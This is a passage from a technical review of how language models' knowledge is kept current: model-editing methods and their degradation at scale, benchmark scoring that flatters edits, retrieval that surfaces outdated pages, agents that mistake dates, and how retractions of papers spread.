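R is the gap between the desired values and the current ones. C₀ represents the old facts and equals λ times the average of kkᵀ over a sample of text. A larger λ protects old facts more strongly, and a typical value is 15,000. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME as requiring the new fact to hold exactly and MEMIT as allowing a small error. MEMIT also spreads each change over several layers, six in the model GPT-J. After 10,000 MEMIT edits, GPT-J gave the new answer to 96.7% of direct questions and 89.7% of reworded ones. After 10,000 ROME edits in a row, those figures were 21.0% and 19.6%, and accuracy on unrelated questions had dropped from 27.0% to 0.9%.

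MEMIT still trades old facts against new ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to remove the trade-off by allowing only changes that have no effect on protected keys. They collect the keys of 100,000 Wikipedia facts in a matrix K₀ and find the directions in which K₀K₀ᵀ is practically zero, meaning that the protected keys hardly use them. A projection matrix P keeps only those directions, so that ΔPK₀ = 0 for any Δ. The update is

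ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹,

where Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits and I is the identity matrix, which keeps the change small.

In the example above, protecting k₂ and ignoring the I term gives the update e(k − 0.6k₂)ᵀ/0.64. This makes the full change for k and none for k₂, but the update is 1.25 times as large as the unprotected one. With an overlap of 0.95, it would be 3.2 times as large. Protection therefore requires a larger update when subjects are more similar, and a larger update can affect the outputs for keys outside the protected sample.

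The measured results fit this. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit had 98.9% efficacy and MEMIT 65.7% on CounterFact, a standard set of deliberately false facts. AlphaEdit's specificity fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, even though Fang and colleagues had proved that protected knowledge would not change. CounterFact measures specificity with questions about close neighbours of the edited subject, while the proof covers only the keys in K₀.

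Other methods leave the model's original weights unchanged and keep edits in an added memory. SERAC stores them outside the model and sends related questions to a second, smaller model. GRACE attaches a table to one layer and substitutes a stored value when the layer's input is close enough to a stored key. IKE writes the new fact into the prompt along with worked examples. With these methods an editor can delete an entry without disturbing the others, but the system has to recognise which questions an entry applies to.

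### Thousands of edits

In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), researchers edited GPT-J one fact at a time, using facts from a set of 2,000 in CounterFact. They compared two editing methods, MEMIT and ROME. MEMIT lost just over a third as many earlier edits as ROME, but its specificity, or how well it left unrelated facts unchanged, still declined continuously.

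Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, identified two likely causes, one of which is overfitting. Before editing, Llama 3 8B assigned an average probability of 0.49 to the correct answers it knew. It assigned edited answers an average of 0.75 after AlphaEdit and 0.99 after a batch version of ROME. The search for v\* had continued long after the new answer became the most probable one.

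The other is growth in the edited matrices. Over 10,000 edits, a matrix's norm, which measures its overall size, grew to more than ten times its original value with MEMIT and about twice with AlphaEdit. Larger matrices produce larger outputs, and since a model adds up the outputs of its layers, the edited layers begin to outweigh the rest. Layer 8 of Llama 3 normally contributes about 1% of the total size of these outputs. After 10,000 edits, it contributed almost 40% with MEMIT and 7% with AlphaEdit.

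Gupta and colleagues' method, ENCORE, stops the search for v\* as soon as the new answer is the most probable in every test context. It also adds a penalty on the size of the weight change, which turns MEMIT's formula into

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(λₚK₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ + λₙI)⁻¹,

where λₚ sets how strongly to protect old facts and λₙ how strongly to limit growth. With ENCORE, Llama 3 8B took 10,000 edits without a noticeable loss on six general language tests. Efficacy was 88.8%, compared with 49.7% for MEMIT.

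However, the general tests do not measure damage to neighbouring facts, so an operator who relied on them could easily miss it. ENCORE's specificity after 10,000 edits was only 60.1%. CounterFact counts a neighbouring fact as intact if its true answer remains more probable than the false one used in the edit, so random guessing would score 50%.

AlphaEdit has a similar limit. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) reproduced its main editing scores, then tested the method with up to 10,000 edits. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also made the models worse at general tasks and at refusing harmful requests. Results were uneven on newer model families, which Suresh and Hariharan attribute to the method's assumptions about how a network is built.

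### Real changes from Wikidata

CounterFact's facts are false by design. ZsRE, the other common benchmark, is a question-answering set that editing studies use with either true or made-up answers. Neither tracks changes in the world. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) built WikiBigEdit to track them, as described in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*. They compared successive copies of Wikidata from February to July 2024 and turned the differences into 506,035 question-answer pairs.

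On Llama 2 7B, three editing methods (ROME, a revised version of ROME, and MEMIT) collapsed within the first few hundred edits. A fourth, WISE, which stores edits in separate copies of some weights, lasted longer, but its accuracy fell back to the unedited model's within 10,000 edits.

Two more general approaches did better across five models. Retrieval from a store of the new question-answer pairs scored almost perfectly on the original questions, because the store contained them. It scored 79% on reworded questions and 66% on questions in the voice of a pirate, detective or other character. It hardly helped with questions that combined two facts, and it at most doubled the time to answer.

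The other approach was continual fine-tuning, which trains the model further on each batch of new facts. Thede and colleagues used LoRA, a technique that trains small added matrices and keeps the original weights fixed. Plain LoRA worked well for about 100,000 updates, but then its accuracy fell to the unedited model's level or below. They then tried merging the matrices from each step with the earlier ones, using a weight of 0.25. Merging was worse at first but overtook plain LoRA after about 100,000 updates, with very little forgetting.

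The comparison did not include AlphaEdit, ENCORE or later methods, so it does not show that all editing fails at this scale. WikiBigEdit is also a better test of adding facts than of replacing them. A change in Wikidata often does not reflect a change in the world, and the benchmark includes newly added facts as well as altered ones. One of its questions is about who supervised the doctorate of Omar Khayyám, who died in the twelfth century. Thede and colleagues also removed cases in which a subject and relation had several answers, which may have excluded many offices with a series of holders, since Wikidata often keeps former holders on file.

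### The cost of continued training

Unlike LoRA, continued pretraining usually adjusts all the model's weights. The developer trains the model on new documents with the original next-word task. Nobody has to turn the news into triples first, and the finished model answers as fast as before. The main risk is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages what the model learned earlier. Plain LoRA's decline on WikiBigEdit is an example, though training on short question-answer pairs is only a rough stand-in for training on documents.

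Editing one fact takes seconds, but editing hundreds of thousands takes weeks. Gupta and colleagues measured 3.35 seconds per edit for ENCORE and 9.44 for AlphaEdit on Llama 3 8B, so editing in all of WikiBigEdit would take about 20 and 55 days, respectively. Training on the same facts is much faster. WikiBigEdit contains 6.9 million word fragments, and Thede and colleagues trained on each step ten times. By the usual rule of thumb of six calculations per weight per fragment, this would take one modern AI chip a few hours. Full retraining requires far more computation. Llama 3's original training used 15 trillion fragments, more than 200,000 times as many as the ten passes over WikiBigEdit.

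Editing is quicker than a training run for a few urgent corrections, but further training is probably faster and more stable for a month's worth of changes, unless the editing method is much faster than ENCORE.

### Newer methods

RLEdit, introduced in *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), is much faster. It uses a second, small network to produce the weight changes. Earlier networks of this kind failed after about 100 edits because they had learned to edit only the original model. Li and colleagues trained theirs by reinforcement learning on whole sequences of edits, rewarding it for inserting the current fact, keeping recent ones and making small changes. After 8,000 ZsRE edits, Llama 3 8B scored 89% on efficacy with RLEdit and 87% with AlphaEdit. On Mistral 7B, RLEdit scored 71% and AlphaEdit 0%. Each edit took about 0.22 seconds, including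 the time to train the small network, so WikiBigEdit would take roughly 31 hours.

LightEdit keeps its edits outside the model. Jung, Lee and Lim (2026), in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, describe a system that retrieves up to five stored facts, filters out those irrelevant to the question and puts the rest in the prompt. It also makes the old answer less likely by adjusting the probability of the first word fragment:

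log p′ = log p(new context) − α log p(old answer),

where α sets the strength of the adjustment and 0.2 worked best. After 1,000 edits, LightEdit's average over efficacy, generalisation and specificity was 93 to 98% on three datasets. Most of the benefit came from the filter. On ZsRE, plain retrieval averaged 76%, adding the filter raised this to 93%, and suppressing the old answer as well brought it to 97%.

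Jung and colleagues also found that AlphaEdit reduced Llama 3's average score on four general tests from 0.61 to 0.23 after 1,000 edits, which is hard to reconcile with the stability Suresh and Hariharan saw up to 3,000 edits. Batch size may explain part of the difference. Fang and colleagues inserted 100 facts per update, so 1,000 edits would change the weights only ten times, compared with 1,000 times if each fact were inserted separately.

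| Method | Where it keeps edits | Longest sequence | Test facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENCORE | Original weights | 10,000 | CounterFact, ZsRE |
| RLEdit | Original weights | Over 20,000 | ZsRE, FEVER, CounterFact |
| LightEdit | Outside memory | 1,000 | ZsRE, CounterFact, RippleEdits |
| LoRA with merging | Small added matrices | 506,035 | Wikidata changes |

Neither RLEdit nor LightEdit has results on a stream of recent changes, so their scores do not address Thede and colleagues' criticism. Some later papers use WikiBigEdit, including *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) and *HoReN* (2026). *HoReN* points out that WikiBigEdit's specificity questions are much harder than ZsRE's because they concern the same subject as the edit. Many existing methods that pass on ZsRE fail there.

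### How scoring flatters edits

Many published scores overstate the accuracy a user would see. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) examines teacher forcing, a scoring method that gives the model the correct answer so far and has it predict only the next fragment. Suppose the right answer is "Ho Chi Minh City" and the model starts with "Bình", so a user would get a wrong answer. Under teacher forcing, the scorer replaces "Bình" with "Ho", and the model may well get the remaining three words right. When the models wrote their own answers instead, scores fell for every editing method, and the weakest methods fell furthest.

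CounterFact's efficacy score counts an edit as successful if the new object is more probable than the old one, even if a third, invented answer is more probable than both.

Most tests also leave out negative sentences. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested edits with statements such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English". The outputs were almost the same as after an edit with "is", and changing "is" to "is not" in the test question also made little difference. This suggests that the edits had tied a name to a word, largely regardless of what the sentence asserted.

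### Do the consequences follow?

A changed fact usually changes others. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) gives the example of an edit that replaces Rishi Sunak with Keir Starmer as British prime minister, which should also change the model's answer about the prime minister's spouse. RippleEdits, a benchmark by Roi Cohen and colleagues, tests such inferences. It also includes questions that reverse the fact or use another name for the subject, and it checks whether the model still gives correct answers that it gave before the edit.

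Jung and colleagues ran 1,000 edits from RippleEdits on Llama 3. With AlphaEdit, the model gave the new fact 98% of the time but answered only 48% of the related questions correctly, up from 27% before editing. With LightEdit, it answered 96% of the related questions correctly.

*UNIEDIT* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern across 25 fields of knowledge, using questions that often combine several of these difficulties. Unedited Llama 3.1 8B scored 52% on the related questions. ROME scored 51%, AlphaEdit 55% and GRACE 52%, so these methods barely helped the model answer questions beyond the edited sentence. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 69% and SERAC 84%. IKE, which puts the new fact in the prompt, reached 90%, probably because the model can reason from that fact as it would from any other sentence.

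The key-value picture offers a reason for the gap. An edit to "the United Kingdom has as prime minister" changes the value that W returns for the United Kingdom's key. A question about what office Starmer holds produces a different key, so the edit does not directly affect the answer. Someone who edits weights would have to list the consequences of a change and edit each one, which requires a dependency record.

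### Do edits survive later training?

After editing facts in a model, developers often fine-tune it, for instance to improve its reasoning or tone. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) shows that this can remove the edits even if the training examples are unrelated to the edited facts. The amount lost depends on the editing method and the task.

*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that fine-tuning erased AlphaEdit's edits more readily than MEMIT's. AlphaEdit protects existing knowledge by placing edits in directions that this knowledge hardly uses. The paper suggests that this makes the edits fragile, because later training can overwrite those directions with little effect on its own objective. With MEND, which trains a separate network to make edits, a larger share of edits disappeared when the model had received more of them. Fine-tuning sometimes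 made failed edits begin to work. After 1,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL, it raised the success rate by 3.4 percentage points.

A successful check just after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the edit will survive the model's next round of training. Any fine-tuning should trigger a recheck of every edit.

### Can an editor change a fact twice, or undo an edit?

If Davis succeeds Baker as mayor, the editor has to insert Davis in a later update, because MEMIT's definition doesn't allow two different answers for the same subject and relation in one batch. With AlphaEdit, that update conflicts with the term meant to protect earlier edits, because the city's key is now in both K₁, the keys whose values are being changed, and Kₚ, the keys whose values were changed before.

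Let n be the squared length of the key, and suppose that P leaves the key unchanged. The formula then implies that, on a single layer, the first edit achieves n/(n + 1) of the intended change and the second achieves n/(2n + 1). If n is 100, these are 99% and just under 50%. A third edit would achieve about 33%. AlphaEdit works on five layers of Llama 3, so later layers can make up part of the shortfall, and half the change may still be enough to put Davis ahead of Baker. But the method weakens repeated edits to the same fact, which are needed when facts keep changing. An editor could avoid this by first removing the city's key from Kₚ, if someone had recorded which key belongs to which fact. The problem does not show up in benchmarks that give each fact only one new answer.

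Editing several facts about one subject causes a related difficulty, because ROME derives the key from the subject's name alone. A person's employer and birthplace therefore have the same key (an overlap of 1). *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) presents a method called RoSE for such cases. RoSE outperformed the alternatives through 40 consecutive edits on Qwen2.5 7B, but on Llama 3.1 8B its overall score fell from 67% at 20 edits to 59% at 40.

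An operator who saved an edit's weight change can subtract it to undo the edit. This works perfectly if the edit was the latest one, but subtracting an older edit can leave errors. In the earlier example, the editor had already repaired the second fact by adding −0.6e. Subtracting the first edit now would restore the first fact only in part and leave the second wrong by −0.6e, because the error that the repair cancelled would be gone. The safest course is to return to the original weights and reapply all the remaining edits.

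Even if nobody saved the change, traces of it may remain in the weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that ROME's rank-one updates leave a pattern that can help identify the edited layer and the relation involved.

A fact that loses its support is harder to handle than a second change of mayor. If the city withdraws its notice about Baker and names nobody else, the claim about Baker should become "unverified", but ROME and its successors need a new object to insert. An editor could try inserting "unknown", although the results for negative sentences give little reason to expect the model to treat it as a statement about evidence. In an outside memory, the editor can mark the entry "unverified".

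### What happens to the old answer?

After Baker takes office, "Adams" is still the right answer to a question about 2024, but an edit to the weights can easily replace that answer too. ROME averages its key over random preceding texts and optimizes its new value with such texts before the question, so that the edit works regardless of context. A phrase such as "In 2024" is also preceding text, so the edit can override it. The method doesn't specify a start date for the new answer, and the usual specificity questions would not detect the error because they cover other subjects or relations.

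High scores on CounterFact or ZsRE are not evidence that a model can still answer questions about the past. Thede and colleagues mention two benchmarks that test consistency over time, AToKE and ChronoEdit, but describe them as limited in scale and scope.

An outside memory can store both mayors with the dates each held office, but this helps only if the system uses the dates. LightEdit stores the new fact, and whenever its filter judges that fact relevant to a question, it lowers the probability of the old answer. If the filter selects Baker's entry for a question about 2024, LightEdit will make the correct answer less likely.

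## Does looking facts up at answer time keep answers current?

A system that looks facts up when someone asks a question can answer that Baker is mayor even if the model never learned that Baker replaced Adams, as long as the system finds a document that names Baker and the model uses it. Software first collects documents, splits them into passages and stores them in an index. When a question arrives, it searches the index for similar passages, ranks them and puts the top few in the model's prompt. Any of these stages can favor an outdated page over a current one.

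### How an outdated page reaches the prompt

Suppose a user asks "Who is the mayor?" on 15 April, six weeks after Baker took office. If the software last copied the city's website in February, its index holds only the page about Adams, and no later stage can correct the error. Many systems also save search results to avoid paying for the same search twice, so a user in April may get an answer found for someone else in February. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) describes a system that estimates the risk that a saved result is out of date, partly from how quickly the website tends to change, and runs a new search if the risk is too high.

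Adding the new page to the index does not remove the old one unless the software recognises them as versions of one document. Matching versions is harder when documents move. *Still Fresh?* (2026), which compared 2024 and 2025 copies of programming documentation, cites a file that moved from one software project, LangChain, to another, LlamaIndex. An index that tracks each project separately could keep the old copy and treat the new one as unrelated.

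The search stage usually relies on shared words or on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. An embedding search compares the question's list q with the passage's list d:

cos(q, d) = q·d / (|q||d|).

The score is close to 1 when the two texts have similar meanings. *TEMPS* (2026) points out that neither method has a mechanism for time. The score doesn't depend on whether a passage is true on a given date. "Adams is the mayor" and "Baker is the mayor" differ only in a name that the question doesn't contain, so they score almost the same. In an example from *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026), a doctor asks about a patient's current status, and the patient's old cancer drug and current treatment both score 0.8.

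Similarity scores don't reliably distinguish an update from a repetition either. Yadav compared pairs of statements and found an average similarity of 0.81 for contradictions and 0.80 for restatements. An update may change only a port number, which alters a sentence less than rephrasing it does. There were only 22 contradictions and 32 restatements, but their scores overlapped so widely that no cut-off would separate them safely.

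Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HOH*, measured how often outdated pages get through. They built their questions from monthly copies of Wikipedia:

1. A program compares two copies of each article, starting with June and July 2024, and picks out the sentences that changed.
2. A small language model, trained on 2,000 sentence pairs that people had checked, discards changes that affect only the wording.
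3. A larger model writes a question about each changed fact and records both answers. When the basketball player Russell Westbrook changed teams, "Denver Nuggets" became the current answer and "Los Angeles Clippers" the outdated one.
4. The program repeats the comparison every month. If a fact changes again, the answer that was current joins the outdated ones.

This produced 96,124 questions and a searchable collection of 219,463 documents, including old versions of the articles. An ordinary keyword search put a document with the current answer in its top five results for 87% of questions and one with an outdated answer for 88%. The better of two embedding models put a current passage in the top five for 73% of questions and an outdated one for 55%. Adding a reranker, a model that reads the question and each passage together, didn't solve the problem because it raised both shares, to 78%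 and 57%.

### What one outdated passage does to the answer

The model could still find the current answer by reading the dates. Ouyang and colleagues gave three models today's date and the date each passage last changed, and told them to prefer the most current information. Every prompt in the comparison below contained two passages, one with the current answer. The figures are the percentages of correct answers.

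| Model | Other passage has no answer | Other passage is outdated | Outdated, newest first | Outdated, oldest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93 | 83 | 90 | 75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90 | 68 | 71 | 64 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 80 | 56 | 42 | 70 |

The passages in the second and third columns were ordered by relevance. One outdated passage lowered the largest model's score by 10 percentage points and the smaller models' scores by 22 and 24. Putting the newest passage first raised the scores of both Llama models but sharply lowered Qwen's, so an operator has to test a model before choosing an order for it. The models gave more wrong answers when the search found only outdated passages than when it found nothing useful, because in the latter case they tended to reply that they didn't know.

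These are 2024 models, and the outdated passages were earlier versions of the same Wikipedia articles. Old pages on the open web differ more from current pages, which could make them easier to spot as outdated or more persuasive.

Supplying documents can raise a model's overall accuracy while spoiling some answers it gets right unaided. Özer and Yıldız (2025), in *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict*, asked which team a player belonged to in a given year, then supplied old and new copies of the player's Wikipedia page. Llama 3.1 70B answered 62% of the questions correctly without documents. On those questions, its accuracy fell to 83% with the whole page from around the right year and to 76% with the latest version. Some drop is expected, since a few of the original correct answers will have been lucky guesses. On the questions it had got wrong, the same pages raised accuracy from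 zero to 65% and 62% respectively. Overall accuracy therefore rose from 62% to about 76% with the page from the right period and 71% with the latest one. Selecting only the relevant passages from the page nearest the right year raised overall accuracy to about 87%.

Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, a study of memory for AI agents. They gave two models numbered statements and told them that a higher-numbered statement replaces a lower-numbered one on the same subject. When each prompt contained the latest statement and three unrelated ones, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. The researchers then replaced one unrelated statement with the outdated one, and accuracy fell to 45% for Qwen2.5 7B and 88% for Qwen3 14B. In all 50 new errors, the model gave the old value.

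The statements were invented, however, and the outdated value was often true in reality. One early statement correctly named Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one replaced him with Thomas Kyd. The models may therefore have answered "Beaumarchais" because of what they learned in training. As Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge, repeating the test with unfamiliar names or with the order reversed would show how much of the effect comes from the outdated statement itself.

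When Poikarayil and colleagues raised the limit on retrieved text from 64 to 512 word fragments, Qwen2.5's accuracy on 100 questions fell from 45% to 32%, although the latest statement was in the prompt every time. Even when no old statement interferes, a model can receive the right update and still fail to work out what follows from it. In *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026), the search always ranked the right update first, yet on questions that needed two facts, Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 64 points below a reference run with the full context. Weak reasoning by the model may account for some of that gap.

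### Agents that lose track of today's date

Search agents, which choose their own searches and open pages one after another, can also pick up a wrong date. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows*, tested this with RT-QA, a set of 320 Chinese-language questions on topics such as weather, exhibitions and share prices. The answers change too often for a fixed answer key, so each question comes with a short program that gets the current answer from a website during the test.

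In January 2026, the researchers tested eight models and gave each the exact time in its system prompt. Doubao-Seed-1.8 scored highest, at 46.5%, while Claude 4.5 scored 43.0% and GPT-5.2 scored 41.0%. One question mentioned an institute founded in a certain city on 28 October 2025 and asked which exhibitions were starting "this month" at that city's museum. One agent correctly identified the city as Shenzhen, but it treated the date in the clue as the present and searched for exhibitions starting in October 2025 instead of January 2026.

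Zhou and colleagues call this temporal confusion. They argue that it explains why questions with one clue were harder than those with several, because several clues forced the agents to plan more carefully. Averaged across the eight models, accuracy was 37% with one clue and 42% with several, but only 59 questions had several clues. Their direct test of the explanation is weak. When they told the agents to prioritize the current date over any dates found in pages, accuracy on the one-clue questions was 40.4% on 20 January. Without the instruction, it had been 33.0% on 10 January and 40.2% on 15 January, so the apparent gain depends on which earlier day is used for comparison.

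In a separate comparison of prompts for Qwen3-235B, rewriting the prompt to stress current information and to turn phrases like "yesterday" into dates raised accuracy from 16.0% to 28.2%. Adding a warning not to confuse past dates in pages with today's date raised it only to 30.6%. In an analysis of more than 7,000 failures, problems with dates of any kind accounted for 20%, and inadequate searching for 45%. Agents often relied on the short extracts in search results without opening the page, or read only the top few items of a list. An extract can be older than the page it links to, so relying on extracts can also lead to outdated answers.

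### Giving newer documents a bonus

The simplest remedy is to add a bonus for recent documents to the similarity score. Grofsky (2025), in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, uses

score = α cos(q, d) + (1 − α) · 0.5^(age/h),

where α sets the weight of similarity and h is the half-life, the number of days in which the bonus halves. The defaults are α = 0.7 and h = 14 days.

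The recency bonus helps just after Baker takes office. A two-year-old page naming Adams has a similarity of 0.86 to the question, and a week-old page naming Baker has 0.80, so the old page ranks first on similarity alone. With the bonus, the old page scores 0.7 × 0.86 = 0.60, because its bonus has shrunk to almost nothing. The new page scores 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.5^(7/14) = 0.77 and ranks first.

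Two years later, Baker is still mayor. The official notice of her appointment has a similarity of 0.88 but scores only 0.62 because of its age. A week-old article about Carter, who is running for mayor, has a similarity of 0.70 and scores 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70, so it ranks above the notice that correctly names the mayor. With these defaults, a brand-new page beats a very old one unless the old page's similarity is at least 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 higher, a very large gap for two pages on the same topic.

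Raising α to 0.9 would give the right order in both cases, but only narrowly in the earlier one (0.79 for Baker's page against 0.77 for Adams's). The best setting depends on similarity gaps that an operator won't know in advance. Grofsky's results were also sensitive to the weight. In a collection of 849,579 computer login events, the formula always placed the newest relevant item in the top ten with a tuned weight and never with the default. On descriptions of software vulnerabilities, tuning raised the success rate from 0 to 60%. The formula also has to score a wide range of documents, because if the system applies it only to the few most similar ones, it may already have discarded the newest relevant one.

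Some systems multiply similarity by the recency term, which lowers the scores of older items more than adding it does. Wei, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Decayed Vector Search in the Rhythm of TANGO*, illustrate the difference with ten items. The most similar item, at 0.97, is nearly two half-lives old, and it drops to third place with addition and ninth with multiplication. They recommend multiplying for questions that need fresh information and adding when a strong match should stay competitive despite its age.

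Whichever form a system uses, it may lose good documents along with bad ones. When Ouyang and colleagues added a recency penalty to their search engine, the share of questions with an outdated document in the top five fell from 88% to 50%, but the share with a current one also fell, from 87% to 70%. *Submitted and Diagnostic Analysis of Full-Text Temporal Retrieval for LongEval-Sci* (2026) describes a search system for scientific papers that is meant to avoid this by applying different weights to questions about current work, surveys and foundational papers. Some versions still did far worse than before, which the paper attributes to badly chosen weights.

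Another option is to give each kind of fact its own half-life. *Not All Memories Age the Same* does this for medical records, where a blood pressure reading goes out of date far sooner than a genetic test. A half-life of several years for mayors would have kept Baker's notice near the top, provided the article about Carter didn't get a large bonus for being new. But a half-life only estimates how likely a fact is to have changed. It doesn't show whether this mayor resigned yesterday.

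*TimelyRAG* (2026) penalizes passages based on their valid time, the period they cover, instead of their age. A passage gets no penalty if the date in the question falls within that period. Otherwise, the penalty grows with the distance from that date to the nearest end of the period. Baker's notice would then get no penalty for any date in her term, however old the notice was, and Adams's page would still get none for a question about 2024. However, a person or program has to supply the start and end dates.

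### Closing the old record when a new one arrives

MemStrata, the memory system Yadav describes, adds the end dates automatically. When a new value arrives for the same subject and relation, the system records that the old value's period of validity has ended. Searches then cover only records with no end date, so the old value never reaches the model. The system can apply this rule without a language model or a similarity score, but it must extract the subject, relation and value correctly.

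Yadav tested it on four small sets of software facts, each with 20 or 30 pairs of statements that were identical except for the changed value. The answers came from a model with 7 billion weights. The percentages below are correct answers:

| Type of fact | Plain retrieval, may decline | Plain retrieval, must answer | MemStrata, must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function names and similar code details | 43 | 63 | 93 |
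| Configuration values | 25 | 65 | 100 |
| Software versions | 20 | 85 | 100 |
| Web service addresses and parameters | 40 | 65 | 95 |

With plain retrieval, the model declined to answer most questions about configuration values and software versions, which explains much of its low score on them. When it had to answer, it gave the old value for 15 to 40% of questions, compared with 0 to 3% for MemStrata. Removing only the replacement rule cut MemStrata's average accuracy from 99% to 33%, about the same as plain retrieval. The rule lowered accuracy slightly or not at all on two sets of facts that had not changed, where MemStrata scored 82% and 30% and plain retrieval scored 86% and 30%.

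Reranking the passages with a language model didn't help, and neither did checking their relevance. Yadav tested the relevance checker in an earlier version of the system that used similarity and a language model's judgement to decide when one fact replaced another. Without the checker, this version gave outdated answers to 25 to 60% of questions. The checker reduced the rate from 50% to 35% on web service facts but made almost no difference on the other three sets. This makes sense because "port 8000" is just as relevant to a question about the port as "port 8080". Each lookup took about 16 seconds with the checker and two without it.

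The comparison favours MemStrata, the author's own product, because the order in which statements arrived was the only clue to which was current, and plain retrieval had no access to it. A fairer test would include a simple system that shows the model the date of each statement or keeps only the newest match. The experiments by Poikarayil and colleagues suggest that showing the order would not be enough for small models, but keeping only the newest match might work well on such simple facts.

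Ordinary text is harder for the system. It recognised about 97% of the replacements in these tidy sentences but extracted only about 44% of the facts correctly from a messier set, which Yadav considered too flawed to count as a result. When extraction fails, the old record stays open. Because the rule goes by the order in which facts arrive, loading an archive of old newspapers could replace Baker with Adams. Some relations also have several correct values at once, so a rule that allows only one would close the record of a person's older child when the younger child's name arrived.

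Özer and Yıldız tried a related approach that stores facts with dates and keeps all of them available. When a question arrives, the system gives the model every stored value for that subject and relation, and the model chooses by date. This raised Llama 3 8B's overall accuracy, calculated as before, from about 79% with ordinary retrieval to 87%, but made no difference for the 70B model. On questions that asked for every value a fact had ever had, such as all of a player's teams, it raised the larger model's accuracy too, from 68% to 76%.

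For longer texts such as guidelines, a system may need to replace the whole document. *GVD* (2026) finds likely earlier versions by comparing the average embedding of each document's rules. It then matches individual rules in both directions, so that a short document resembling one part of a long guideline isn't mistaken for a new version of that guideline.

### What a search cannot fix

A search can't find a change that nobody has published. If Baker resigns in private on Monday and the city announces it on Thursday, every source will be wrong for three days. A system can at best give the date when its source last confirmed the fact.

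A page can also be new and still repeat an old claim. *The Next Phase of Scientific Fact-Checking* (Deng, Wang and Stevenson, 2025) points out that websites often show only when a page was last edited, not when a particular statement first appeared. Suppose the editor of a travel guide corrects a restaurant's phone number today but leaves a sentence naming Adams as mayor. A recency bonus would favour the guide over the notice of Baker's appointment. MemStrata's rule could do even more damage by treating the sentence as a new fact and closing Baker's record. Counting sources doesn't solve this, because websites copy and paraphrase each other, as Deng and colleagues note. Ten pages naming Adams may all go back to one article from before the change. Tracing the claim to its original source and date would help, but this is much easier for scientific papers, which have publication dates and citations,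 than for ordinary web pages.

A model may also answer without searching. Elbadry and colleagues found that outdated answers are often confident, so a system that searches only when the model's confidence is low will miss many of them. It would be safer to decide based on the type of question. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) sorts questions by how often their answers are expected to change, and an operator could require a search for the fast-changing ones regardless of the model's confidence. This would catch questions about mayors and prices, but it would miss a rare change in a fact that usually stays the same.

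Most of the experiments above used small or older models, and there are few good public measurements of how often today's chatbots give outdated answers. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes the closest recent test. In August 2026, the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions based on false stories to six chatbots and four search engines. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots challenged the false stories more often than the search engines did, and that the AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots. One question concerned an attack in June 2026, so the chatbots probably needed recent information to answer it well. But a chatbot that is good at rejecting stories that were never true could still be poor at noticing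 that a once-correct page is out of date.

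## What happens to conclusions when a source is retracted?

When a journal retracts a drug trial, it changes little beyond the trial's own web page. The reviews that pooled the trial's data, the guidelines that cite those reviews and the language models trained on all of them stay the same until someone updates them. Scientific publishing has shared databases and a technical standard for communicating retractions, so it is a good place to measure how far retractions carry through to the work that relied on them.

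### From the publisher to the reader

A retraction starts with a publisher's decision, and publishers' practices differ widely. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, counted 46,087 retractions between 1997 and early 2026. The rate ranged from 4 per 10,000 publications at Elsevier to 320 at Hindawi, and the median delay between publication and retraction ranged from weeks to years. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which calls its threshold for retraction "extremely high", issued its first retraction in 2020, although its catalogue starts in 1997. A single incident accounts for 98.3% of its 354 retractions, and the ACM keeps removed works in an archive that outsiders cannot inspect. A publisher's retraction rate reflects its willingness to investigate as well as the quality of its papers, so the absence of a retraction notice is weaker evidence that a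 paper is sound at some publishers than at others.

The publisher should then register the retraction with Crossref, the organisation that manages most papers' permanent identifiers (DOIs), but many have not done so. According to Science Editor (2024), Crossref's members had registered just under 14,000 retractions in September 2023, while the Retraction Watch database, which is compiled by hand, contained 43,000. Crossref (2023) put the combined total at around 50,000. That implies an overlap of only about 7,000, so each list lacked thousands of retractions in the other.

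Crossref bought the Retraction Watch database that month. It has since added the entries to its API, where each retraction has the label "publisher" or "retraction-watch" to show who reported it. Crossref warns that the same retraction can appear more than once.

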